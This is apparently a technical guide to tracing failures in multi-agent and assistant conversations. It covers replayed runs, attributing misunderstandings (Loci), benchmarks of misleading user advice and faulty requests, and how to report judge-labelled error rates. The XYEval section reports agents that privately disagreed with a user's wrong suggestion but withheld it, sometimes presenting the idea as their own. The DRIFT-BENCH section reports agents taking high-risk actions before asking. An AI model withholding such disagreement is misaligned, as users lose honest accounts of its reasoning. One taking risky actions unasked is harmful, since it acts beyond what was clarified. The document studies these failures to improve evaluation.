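Restoring a run exactly doesn't make it continue in the same way. In *The Replay Gap* (2026), 707 of 708 restarted runs reproduced the recorded results up to the restart, with one mismatch in 11,702 actions. Yet when the same model then continued with nothing changed, its later actions differed from the original run, sometimes by more than half. The main remedy is to repeat runs and include controls with nothing changed. Using the same random seeds in every condition also helps, where the system allows it.

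Sometimes the restored state is wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. Restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined the next tool failure. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. Investigators should therefore compare a restored run with the original, since comparing only the copies can miss the problem. The experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final grade never changed, so it isn't clear how often such differences affect real tests.

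The number of runs required limits how many suspects an investigator can test. The four conditions in the contract example take 200 partial runs, and the check needs another 50 as controls. A small trial can show which suspects are worth testing in full. Five runs each would probably be enough to tell a 92% success rate from 4%, but not 30% from 4%. At a true rate of 30%, all five runs would fail about 17% of the time, and at 4%, at least one would succeed about 18% of the time.

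A re-run could also send real emails or payments a second time, so the investigator needs a copy of the environment with simulated tools. Shah uses only simulated tools. If the researcher had saved $4,000 as the full price in the firm's records before writing turn 3, correcting only the message would leave the record wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that measuring the full effect of such an error requires restarting from a point before the error changed the environment.

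Edits to messages are especially prone to leaking the answer. Canale and Soulis prevent most leaks by deleting explanatory text from the replacement action, but an investigator testing a message can't delete its text. It is better to have someone who doesn't know the answer write the correction, using only what the sender had seen. Another safeguard is to try the same correction at an unrelated step, because a correction that works equally well there has probably given the answer away. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT, a 2026 method that inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation, uses both a wrong-step control like this and a placebo.

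Finally, an investigator may write a replacement that no agent would have produced, such as a turn 3 that states the tax, explains the whole calculation and reminds the checker to open the contract. Small edits reduce this problem. The investigator can also sample alternative messages from the agent at the same point in the run, as in C3, a method Liu and Li describe for teams of agents.

A developer should also test the actual repair, because the success rate with a corrected message assumes that the researcher always writes one. Suppose a new instruction makes the researcher mention the tax 70% of the time. The expected success rate is then 0.7 × 92% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 66%, well below the 92% from the corrected message.

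## Finding a misunderstanding in a conversation with a user

Failures are harder to trace in a conversation between one assistant and one user than in the contract run. In the contract run, an investigator could compare turn 3 with the contract and see what the researcher had left out. In a conversation, the investigator has to compare the assistant's work with what the user wanted, which the user may never have fully stated.

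Suppose a manager at the firm asks a single assistant to choose a contract. She writes, "We can spend up to $4,000 a month", meaning before tax. The assistant takes the limit to include tax and drops a contract that would have suited her. It has misread her message, but neither of them has written anything false, and no message shows the misreading. The error may become apparent only when she turns down a proposal ten turns later.

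The user can also cause the error by giving wrong advice or changing her mind without saying so. It therefore helps to record what the assistant thought she wanted after each turn. A developer can have the assistant keep a running list of her requirements, noting which message each came from.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) measured how much worse models do when users reveal a request gradually. The researchers split about 100 complete instructions for each of six tasks, such as writing code or solving maths problems, into pieces. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, the average score was 90% when the model got the whole instruction at once and 65% when it got the pieces. Scores fell even in two-turn conversations.

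Each model attempted every instruction ten times, so that its ability could be measured separately from its consistency. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th. When the models received the instruction in pieces, aptitude fell by 15% and unreliability rose by 112%. They could often still do the task on a good attempt, but their results varied much more.

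Laban and colleagues trace the drop to four behaviors. The models wrote long replies, offered complete solutions too early, guessed details that the user hadn't given yet, and relied too heavily on their own earlier answers. An investigator can therefore start at the assistant's first complete answer, list every detail in it that the user hadn't yet supplied, and check which of those guesses remained in the final answer.

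The models in that study are now old, but later ones show the same weakness. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which includes tests of GPT 5.1 and 5.5, reports that accuracy drops by up to about 30% from the single-turn level when the user's request changes during the conversation. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the average score of ten models on questions that combine several facts fell 17%, from 0.230 to 0.190, when each question came in pieces. Letting the models look up sources raised the scores but didn't close the gap.

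*Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes that training five models to behave in conversation as they already did with a complete request largely closes the gap for incomplete requests, though its test set has only about 100 instructions per task. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures in multi-turn conversation to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model understands, which is the kind of error an investigator would look for here.

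### Corrections as a starting point

Users often notice a misunderstanding first, so an investigator can start with their corrections. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied how people and assistants establish that they understand each other in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*. They used logs from two chat services and a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. They labelled each turn with GPT-4o-mini, whose labels matched human ones reasonably well.

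Users corrected the assistant in 18% of their turns when it was a language model and 3% when it was a person. Language models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people. The two kinds of conversation covered different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

In the paper, models asked for clarification in 2% of turns, as did people playing the assistant. The paper's best-known finding, that models are three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification, is weaker than it sounds because it compares the models with their own users, who asked in 6% of turns.

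The chance that a user's turn corrected, rephrased or restarted a request rose from 0.12 at the start of a conversation to 0.30 right after another such turn. This doesn't prove that the first misunderstanding caused the second, since difficult requests could account for both, but it suggests reading backwards from the first correction instead of the last. That correction may be in another log, since 10.7% of sessions on one service began with a user retrying a request from the previous half hour.

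### Working out which reading was wrong

Sometimes a user says no without explaining what is wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) presents Loci, a method that uses such a rejection to estimate which of the assistant's earlier interpretations was wrong. Loci treats each exchange as adding a constraint that excludes some of the things the user might want. If the user turns out to want something that a constraint excluded, that constraint was wrong.

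Suppose the assistant has drawn three constraints from its conversation with the manager:

1. The contract costs at most $4,000 a month, tax included.
2. It runs for one year.
3. It includes telephone support.

There are five contracts on offer. Only A meets all three constraints, so the assistant proposes A, and the manager rejects it. At least one constraint must therefore be wrong. The remaining four contracts are equally likely at the outset:

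| Contract | Price with tax | Term | Telephone support | Constraints that exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $4,800 | One year | Yes | 1 |
| C | $4,560 | One year | Yes | 1 |
| D | $3,600 | Two years | Yes | 2 |
| E | $3,300 | Two years | No | 2 and 3 |

Loci first asks how well each contract fits the constraints the assistant recorded. Let ρ be the reliability of a constraint, meaning how likely it was to be right before the rejection. Let q be the error weight, which reflects how likely this particular mistake would be. For contract x, constraint i contributes

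L(i, x) = ρ if it allows x, and (1 − ρ)q if it excludes x.

The method multiplies these contributions together, along with x's starting probability, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives b(x), the belief that the manager wants x. Here ρ is 0.9 and q is 1:

| Contract | Product of the three contributions | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.321 |
| C | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.321 |
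| D | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.321 |
| E | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.036 |

The score of a constraint is the total belief in the contracts that it excludes:

- Constraint 1 excludes B and C, so its score is 0.162 ÷ 0.252 ≈ 0.64.
- Constraint 2 excludes D and E, so its score is 0.090 ÷ 0.252 ≈ 0.36.
- Constraint 3 excludes only E, so its score is 0.009 ÷ 0.252 ≈ 0.04.

The tax limit is the constraint most likely to be wrong, even though nothing the manager or the assistant wrote looks wrong. The scores add up to the expected number of wrong constraints, which is slightly more than 1 because two constraints would be wrong under E.

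A simpler method counts the contracts that would become available if the assistant dropped one constraint. That gives two for constraint 1, one for constraint 2 and none for constraint 3. This method leaves out E, which makes little difference when errors are rare. If each constraint had only a 60% chance of being right, E would matter more, and the Loci scores would be 0.55, 0.45 and 0.18.

### Keep, verify or remove

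A suspect constraint may still be right. Removing it would then throw away something the manager had already told the assistant, but checking it costs her another question. Loci's repair rule takes the constraint with the highest score and compares that score with two thresholds:

- **Keep:** below the lower threshold, the assistant leaves its constraints alone and carries on.
- **Verify:** between the thresholds, it asks the user whether the constraint is right, and removes it if not.
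- **Remove:** at or above the upper threshold, it drops the constraint without asking.

After verifying or removing a constraint, it applies the rule to the next one.

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 (chosen for illustration), the assistant asks, "Does the $4,000 limit include tax?" The manager says no, and the assistant removes constraint 1. Constraint 2 has a score of 0.36, so the assistant checks it too, and the manager confirms the one-year term. This rules out D and E, the score of constraint 3 falls to 0, and the assistant goes back to choosing between B and C.

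The second question was avoidable because D and E both satisfy constraint 1, so her first answer had already ruled them out. In their main tests, Morosini and colleagues didn't let the method learn from a "no", because in a game of yes-or-no questions this would also have revealed the right answer. An assistant choosing contracts could learn from a "no".

The rule keeps the constraints when something other than a misunderstanding probably caused the rejection. If a sixth contract had also met all three constraints, its product would have been 0.9³ = 0.729, and constraint 1's score would have dropped to 0.17. The assistant would then probably have understood the manager correctly but picked the wrong one of two suitable contracts.

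### How well Loci works

Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci on a game of 20 Questions, in which the assistant narrows down a hidden target. A program corrupted some of the assistant's constraints, so the researchers knew which were wrong. At the highest error rate, when failed games had 2.7 wrong constraints on average, Loci ranked a wrong one first in 74.4% of failures. The counting method, the best alternative, did so in 62.8%. The two performed about equally well when errors were rare.

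They then let Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, ask its own questions and make its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer additional turns than the best alternative, depending on the subject of the game. It took about 8 on average, compared with about 20. Part of this advantage comes from the repair rule, because the alternatives had to verify every suspect while Loci could also remove one without asking. When Loci also had to verify every suspect, the reduction was 35% to 50%.

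Having Llama look for its own mistakes worked less well. When every suspect was verified, Loci's ranking led to 41% fewer additional turns than Llama's. A stronger model might diagnose itself better. On task-oriented conversations, such as finding a cheap hotel in the east of a city, the gain was smaller, at 2.63 turns compared with 3.17 for starting over.

Loci needs a finite list of possible intents that includes the true one. If the manager wanted a contract that wasn't on the list, Loci would still divide the blame among the three constraints, perhaps wrongly. The user must also answer verification questions correctly and reject a bad proposal clearly, because Loci can't use a reply like "I'll think about it." If the manager has changed her mind since the first turn, Loci will blame a constraint that was right when the assistant recorded it.

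Hotel searches and tool calls with a few fixed fields come close to meeting these conditions. For open-ended requests, such as drafting a strategy, nobody can list the possible intents in advance, so an investigator has to go back to comparing interpretations by hand.

### When the user's advice is wrong

A user's message can mislead an assistant even when the assistant understands it perfectly. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks, leaving the task and its correct solution unchanged. For example, a user might describe a software bug and then confidently blame an unrelated file. The agent was free to ignore the suggestion. The table shows the percentage change in score from the original task.

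| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | −11.2 | −22.7 | −26.5 | −37.2 | −25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | −16.1 | −20.5 | −10.5 | −9.2 | −10.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | −16.2 | −16.5 | +2.4 | −20.3 | −30.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | −9.1 | −24.2 | −20.0 | −34.4 | −46.7 |
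| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | −8.7 | −15.9 | −6.3 | −11.6 | −11.2 |
| MCP-Atlas (use of many tools) | −6.0 | −20.6 | −17.8 | −18.0 | −26.2 |

A control supports the conclusion that the suggestions themselves caused most of the damage. When Wu and colleagues told three Gemini models exactly which suggestion was wrong, most of the drops shrank to a few percent. A general warning about misguided suggestions helped less, reducing Gemini 3.5 Flash's drop on τ²-bench only from 37.2% to 20.1%.

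The agents had often noticed the problem. In τ²-bench, they disagreed with the user in their private reasoning in 92.1% of traces on average, but in 23% to 34% of those traces, depending on the Gemini model, the agent never told the user. An investigator can detect this withheld disagreement, one of the kinds of misleading message described earlier, only if the log includes the agent's reasoning. The remedy is for the agent to check users' claims if it missed the problem, and to tell the user if it noticed.

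In a harder version of the test, the simulated user kept insisting on an unhelpful suggestion until the agent explained why it was unhelpful. This added at most about five percentage points to any drop in performance, and one drop got smaller. In one airline conversation, the agent correctly refused to refund a completed flight, but when the customer asked, "Are you calling me a liar?", the agent unnecessarily transferred her to a human colleague.

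Agents that followed bad advice usually did so early in the run, and some later presented the user's suggestion as their own. An investigator who finds a wrong theory in the agent's reasoning should therefore search the user's messages for it before concluding that the agent invented it.

### Faulty requests and changing goals

Requests can go wrong in ways other than bad advice. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts faulty requests into four groups and adds each kind of fault to tasks that at least two of three models had solved. The table gives the average relative drop in success for seven models that were not allowed to ask questions. Its examples are invented.

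| Fault | Example | Drop on operating systems and databases | Drop on online services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intention | "Do something about our contracts" | 44% | 18% |
| False premise | "Renew the contract that ends in May", when none does | 41% | 34% |
| Missing or distracting details | "Renew the contract", without saying for how long | 50% | 20% |
| Unclear expression | "Renew the big one" | 46% | 13% |

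Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an agent that can't ask questions has no way to learn a missing detail. When details were missing from operating system and database tasks, allowing questions raised success by 11.5 to 22.6 percentage points for six of the seven models. The paper gives conflicting baseline scores for the seventh, GPT-5.2, so its gain is uncertain.

In tasks involving online services, agents succeeded less often when they were allowed to ask questions. Some began to make formatting errors in their tool calls, and others gave up after a technical fault. In the operating-system and database tasks, when a request contained a false premise or lacked details, agents took a high-risk action before asking anything about 70% of the time.

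In September 2026, a team that included two of the same researchers published a successor, Drift-Bench++, in which faults can combine and the user's goal can change. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, describe each goal as a list of conditions, such as black wide-leg jeans in a certain size for under $20. A model then writes a faulty version of the request, which has to pass three checks:

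1. Two models from different families must identify the same change to the conditions.
2. A program checks that the wording hides or alters only what it is supposed to.
3. The benchmark carries out both the true request and the faulty one as written, and the results must differ in the expected way.

For instance, replacing "under $20" with "options that fit my budget" increased the number of acceptable purchases from 14 to 25. The third check matters because a model told to write a misleading request may produce one that changes nothing.

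The simulated user also has limited patience. The standard user starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each question and 4 for each rejected proposal, so three questions and one rejected proposal use up all the points. The user's goal may also change during the conversation, sometimes because of a question the agent asked, and the user doesn't announce the change.

The next table gives average success in percent for agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with one fault per request and changing goals.

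| Tasks | Never asks | Simply told to ask | Best method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 52.5 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| τ²-bench retail | 49.9 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
| τ²-bench airline | 46.6 | 55.3 | 59.5 |

Asking the user questions helps most in the retail tasks, but even the best methods fail often. When requests combined up to four types of fault, the strongest agent that asked questions outperformed one that never asked by a wider margin on all three sets of tasks.

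A successful conversation can contain a misunderstanding that happened not to matter. On WebShop, the agent that was simply told to ask questions succeeded in 19% of tasks after finding out all the hidden requirements, and in another 31% without finding them all.

Changing goals also make tracing harder, because the assistant's understanding of what the user wants can be correct at one turn and out of date at the next. Zhang, Chao and colleagues test for this by checking a failed final answer against the user's previous goal. If the answer would have met that goal, the assistant was working towards an outdated goal. An investigator should judge the assistant's understanding at each turn by what the user wanted at that turn.

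These faults also occur outside simulations. Zhang, Chao and colleagues analysed 16,596 conversations from a commercial agent platform. Among the conversations on which two judges strictly agreed, they found some mismatch between what the user asked for and what the user intended in 23.7%. Conversations with a mismatch needed more tool calls and received lower scores on average. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on the platform's own record of what each user wanted, and the company has not released the data.

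### When the simulated user makes the mistake

Most of these tests use a language model as the user, and that model can make mistakes. It may leave out a requirement, invent one, reveal everything at once or accept a wrong proposal. For example, the τ-bench customer described in the first section confirmed a booking and ended the conversation in the same message. If an investigator reads only the conversation, such an error looks like the assistant's failure.

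Laban and colleagues read several hundred of their conversations and found errors by the simulated user or the other supporting components in fewer than 5%. In fewer than 2%, the errors put the assistant at a disadvantage. These errors are too rare to explain a drop from 90% to 65%, but they matter when someone traces a single failure. Among failed runs, the share caused by the simulator could be higher than 2%, because its errors make a run more likely to fail.

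Drift-Bench++ limits these errors by restricting what the language model controls. A program tracks the user's current goal, patience and past disclosures, and determines what the user may reveal next. The language model matches the agent's question to a requirement and phrases the permitted information. A separate check then examines the finished message and counts a requirement as disclosed only if the message contains it. Without that check, the record could show that the user had mentioned the tax when the message the agent received did not mention it.

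An investigator should compare each message from a simulated user with that user's instructions and goal at that turn. Suppose the instructions set a limit of $4,000 before tax, but the simulated user, a manager, writes "$4,000 including tax". If the assistant then applies the limit to the total with tax, it has read the message correctly, and the simulator is at fault. The developer should correct the message and rerun the conversation from that point before counting the failure against the assistant.

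## Reporting message errors alongside the final score

Tracing a failure explains one run. To decide what to repair, a developer also needs to know how many failures have the same cause, and other people need to be able to check the count. That depends on how the investigator writes up each case. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends recording every attribution as a claim that a sceptical colleague could dispute. For the contract run, the record might look like this:

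| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First responsible action | Turn 3, where the researcher left out the tax |
| What it changed | The analyst took $4,000 to be the full price |
| How the error travelled | Turn 4 used the price; turns 5 and 6 used the total |
| Evidence | The contract text at turn 2; 92% success with the message corrected, 4% without |
| Alternative considered | Turn 5, where the checker didn't open the contract |
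| Confidence and reviewer | High; the reviewer's name |

### An evaluation of 200 runs

Suppose the firm runs its team of agents once on each of 200 different tasks (all counts here are invented). The team succeeds on 120 and fails on 80, for a final score of 60%. Annotators who don't know the outcomes then label every run.

| | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a misleading message | 60 | 48 | 56% |
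| Without one | 20 | 72 | 22% |

Misleading messages appear in 75% of failed runs and 40% of successful runs. Runs with a misleading message fail 34 percentage points more often than runs without one (95% interval 21 to 46), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is still only an association, because hard tasks may cause both misleading messages and failures. A long contract with many conditions gives the researcher more to leave out and the analyst more to get wrong. The next table splits the same 200 runs in a way that would mean the misleading messages did not cause the failures.

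| Tasks | Failures with a misleading message | Failures without one |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 56 of 70 (80%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Easy | 4 of 38 (11%) | 8 of 77 (10%) |
| All | 60 of 108 (56%) | 20 of 92 (22%) |

Among tasks of similar difficulty, a misleading message makes almost no difference here, yet the totals are the same as before.

Re-runs can distinguish between the two explanations. The developers pick 30 of the 60 failures at random and correct the first misleading message in each. They restart each run several times with the correction and the same number of times without it. They count a failure as rescued if most of the corrected restarts succeed and most of the unchanged ones fail.

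They rescue 18 of the 30, or 60%. If the other 30 failures are similar, correcting the message would rescue about 0.60 × 60 = 36 of the 80 failures, which is 45%. The approximate 95% interval for the rescue rate is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/30) = 0.60 ± 0.175.

Multiplying both ends by 60/80 gives about 32% to 58% of all failures. If task difficulty alone explained the failures, the corrections would have rescued almost none of them.

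The random draw matters because developers who test the most obvious cases first will probably rescue a larger share of them, which makes the estimate for the other failures too high.

### Why 75% and 45% answer different questions

Of the failures, 75% contain a misleading message, and an estimated 45% would have succeeded if somebody had corrected that message. The difference is about 24 failures in which the message misled its reader but the run would have failed anyway, for example because the analyst kept multiplying by eleven.

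A developer who wants to know how often agents mislead one another needs both the 75% for failures and the 40% for successes. The 45% is more useful for deciding whether better messages are worth the effort. If the repair worked every time and broke nothing, the final score would rise from 60% to about (120 + 36)/200 = 78%.

A checker that opened the contract might prevent many of the same failures counted in the 45%, so other causes aren't limited to the remaining 55%. Because repairs can overlap in this way, their shares can add up to more than 100%.

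### How often messages help or harm their readers

Correcting bad messages is only part of the problem, since a reader can also ignore a good one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, measure both with two rates:

- The **correction rate** is how often a reader with a wrong answer ends up right after a message from a sender with the right answer.
- The **preservation rate** is how often a reader with the right answer keeps it after a message from a sender with a wrong answer.

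Both the correction rate and the preservation rate are needed because their average can't distinguish a reader that always copies the sender from one that never changes its answer. The first has a correction rate of 100% and a preservation rate of 0%, the second has the reverse, and both average 50%.

Li and colleagues first had three agents answer each question alone and saved the answers. They then paired each agent with each of the others as both sender and reader, which gave six sender-reader pairs per question. Each reader saw its own earlier reasoning and a message, then answered again. As a control, readers also reconsidered their answers without a message.

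The agents all used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and further tests used the somewhat larger Qwen3-8B. The questions came from benchmarks in medicine (MedQA), school science (ARC-Challenge), school mathematics (GSM8K) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond). With the 4B model, at least one of the three agents was wrong at first on 430 questions, which gives 430 × 6 = 2,580 directed events. In 840 of these, exactly one agent in the pair was right.

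The table shows the 4B model's results in percent, first with no message, then with only the sender's answer, then with the sender's full written reasoning.

| Benchmark | Correction: none / answer / reasoning | Preservation: none / answer / reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 7 / 39 / 80 | 98 / 80 / 42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8 / 39 / 81 | 93 / 63 / 35 |
| GSM8K | 13 / 39 / 51 | 92 / 71 / 52 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 14 / 56 / 75 | 96 / 63 / 47 |

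Messages with full reasoning corrected more readers who were wrong but also misled more who were right. Preservation clearly fell on all four benchmarks, and correction clearly rose on all but GSM8K. The average of the two rates did not clearly change, so the fuller messages seem to have made senders more influential without making readers better at telling good advice from bad. The 8B model showed the same pattern on the two benchmarks where Li and colleagues tested it.

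The final score hides most message errors because correct answers gained from messages offset the ones lost. On MedQA, full reasoning led the reader to a right answer in 86 events where it was wrong without a message, but to a wrong answer in 75 where it had been right, a net gain of 11 out of 720.

Li and colleagues also point to GSM8K, where accuracy varied by only 0.11 percentage points between conditions while preservation varied by 27 points among the three kinds of message they compared there. Two of those kinds pass the sender's internal states instead of text. All three agents were right from the start on 1,225 of the 1,319 questions, which makes the contrast less surprising. Li and colleagues observed only about 10% of the revisions behind the accuracy figures and estimated the rest.

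A stricter instruction didn't remove the trade-off either. When readers of full reasoning on MedQA had to check each claim against the question before deciding, preservation rose from 42% to 67%, but correction fell from 80% to 57%.

The rates come from small models answering questions with one right answer, so they may not hold for larger models or longer tasks. Developers can still use the method if they can get the reader's answer before it sees the message. In the contract run, the checker could work out the yearly cost from the contract before reading the analyst's total. If it got $57,600 and then approved $48,000, that would lower its preservation rate. Neither measure applies to turn 3, because the analyst had no answer of its own to keep or correct.

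### Faults that distort the figures

If only the failures are labelled, the report will include the 75% but not the 40%. If misleading messages were just as common in successes, they wouldn't help explain the failures. That is a real possibility, since many successful debates in the study by Pitre and colleagues contained errors. Jarmak also advises including apparent successes in which nobody checked the result, since some may be failures that the test missed.

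Annotators who know that a run failed may search it until they find something to blame. One warning sign is that almost every failed run is labelled with an error and few successful runs are. Removing the score from the trace helps, but later steps can also reveal the result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges each step only on what the agent knew at the time.

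Later steps help show how a message affected the run. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), model judges scored 2,849 actions from 167 runs as they were shown more and more of what happened next. In a task to put a heated mug in a cabinet, the judge recognised how the earlier steps had contributed to the heating only after seeing the whole run. Annotators can work in two passes, first judging the message from the reader's prompt, then reading on to see what it led to.

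Treating the turns of one run as independent makes the intervals too narrow. If each of the 200 runs had ten messages, the evaluation would contain 2,000 messages but only 200 tasks. One confusing contract could produce five misleading messages, and counting them as five independent observations would overstate the evidence. A reader can spot this error when the sample size behind an interval is larger than the number of tasks.

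The usual remedy is to resample whole tasks. A program draws 200 tasks at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keeps every message from each task it draws. It then recalculates the result and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Li and colleagues resample by question this way, keeping the six directions together.

Jarmak reports that a coding agent's score improved by an average of 0.035 across 370 tasks, with an interval of 0.013 to 0.058, but warns that the interval is probably too narrow. The tasks came from only 46 code repositories, and the calculation did not account for the fact that tasks from the same repository can be related.

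### Checking the judge

If a model does the labelling, its mistakes change the reported shares. Suppose the developers test a judge against the human labels. It flags 90% of the runs that contain a misleading message (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the runs that don't (its specificity). If θ is the true share and p is the share the judge reports, then

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

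For the failures this gives 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 72.5%, and for the successes 48%. The judge's errors reduce the difference between the two groups from 35 points to 24.5. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses the calculation to recover the true share:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the failures, (0.725 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 0.75. The divisor, 0.70, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. When J is small, dividing by it greatly magnifies any error in the other figures.

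The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate in both groups. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions and used one set of judge accuracy figures for both, although the judge's accuracy differed between them. The corrected result ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

The judge's errors can also distort a comparison between failures and successes. Suppose misleading messages appear in 40% of each group, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% in both, but its specificity is 60% for failures and 90% for successes. It will flag misleading messages in 60% of failures and 42% of successes, an 18-point gap where none exists. The developers should therefore measure the judge's accuracy separately for each group, and measure it again if they change the definition of a misleading message.

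Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They asked four judges to find the first mistake in coding runs, and included ten successful runs without telling them. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each marked a mistake in eight of the ten. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, labelling the runs from plain pages that hid the outcome, each marked a mistake in at most one.

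Shen and colleagues also restarted the agent before and after the steps the judges had marked in 47 failed runs. For 66% of the judges' labels, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at the marked step. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. Some of the other labels may still be right, since restarts can miss a mistake the agent makes nearly every time. But the result is good evidence that a judge's label can't replace a re-run.

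Some judges make a more specific kind of mistake. The contradiction judge, for example, marked messages as errors when they were only reporting a teammate's error. An overall accuracy figure can hide this, so it is worth reading a sample of the judge's false alarms.

### "Unresolved" as a verdict

Jarmak argues that when the evidence fits several causes, the correct verdict is "unresolved", with a note of the missing observation that would have settled the question.

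For example, if the log of the contract run lacked the contract text from turn 2, the record should read "origin unresolved; tool result at turn 2 missing".

Readers should be suspicious of an evaluation in which every failure is confidently attributed to exactly one step. The experts in the study by In and colleagues often marked different steps, so some of those attributions were probably forced. Judges also need to be allowed to abstain. The instructions in *VerifyMAS* (2026) let a model name several agents, or return an empty list if it can't confidently identify any.

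Suppose 14 failures in the 200-run evaluation remain unresolved. In nine, the log lacks the tool result that the sender had read. The other five each contain two serious errors, and nobody has re-run them to find out which error mattered. These 14 stay in the total of 80 failures because dropping them would make the attributions look more complete than they are.

### A one-page report

The developers can put the results on one page. The right-hand column continues the invented example.

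| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Final score | 120 of 200 runs succeeded (60%); one run per task |
| Rule of blame | Earliest decisive error |
| Runs with a misleading message | 60 of 80 failures (75%); 48 of 120 successes (40%) |
| Tested effect | Correcting the message rescued 18 of 30 randomly chosen failures; about 45% of all failures depended on it (95% interval 32% to 58%) |
| Recovery rate | A later step corrected the error and the run succeeded in 30 of 108 runs with a misleading message (28%) |
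| Silent failures | 44 of 80 (55%) gave no immediate sign of a problem |
| Judge accuracy | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 80%, against human labels |
| Unresolved cases | 14 of 80: nine lack a tool result, five need a re-run |

The report should define recovery and silent failure because researchers use the terms differently. Rahman and colleagues count every run that succeeds after a mistake as a recovery, and found a rate of 30.5% across 2,518 runs. By that definition, the rate in the example would be 48 of 108, or 44%. That count includes 18 runs in which nobody corrected the message and it turned out not to matter. Rahman and colleagues also call a failure silent if the run ends on a correct step, even if an obvious error message appeared in the middle.

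When people do the labelling, the page should also report how closely they agree. Rahman and colleagues give separate figures for agreement on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa 0.77) and on where the first mistake occurred (kappa 0.73).

The 48 successes with a misleading message may include corrupt successes, so the 60% isn't the share of runs in which everything went well.

### Which repair each pattern suggests

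Reporting how each step of a task went alongside the final score can show where to look next. Jarmak tested a search tool for coding agents and found that the share of tasks for which it returned at least one needed file rose from 33% to 56%. The overall score barely moved, so the next thing to examine was how the agents used the files, not the search. Reporting message errors can help narrow down a problem in the same way.

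| Pattern | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| Misleading messages are more common in failures, and correcting them rescues many runs | Make senders include conditions, dates and sources with each claim |
| Misleading messages are common, but correcting them rescues few runs | Leave the messages alone and work on the skills that the hard tasks require |
| Low preservation rate | Have readers record their own answer and its evidence before they see the message, and explain any change |
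| Low correction rate | Have senders include their evidence as well as their answer |
| Low recovery rate and many silent failures | Give the checker the source document and require it to compare the answer with it |
| Many unresolved cases | Log the missing inputs and tool results |
| Low judge accuracy | Have people label the runs until a better judge passes the test |

In the 200-run example, the first pattern applies, so the developers would begin with the researcher's messages. Because the recovery rate is low, they should probably also give the checker clearer duties. Deleting suspicious messages is a riskier repair because it helps only if the detector is precise enough.

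After a repair, the developers should run all 200 tasks again, including those that succeeded before, and count the changes in both directions. If the new instruction turns 30 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures, the final score rises by only nine percentage points, and the developers should trace the 12 new failures next. They also need fresh runs with the old instruction for comparison, as they do when re-running a single failure.
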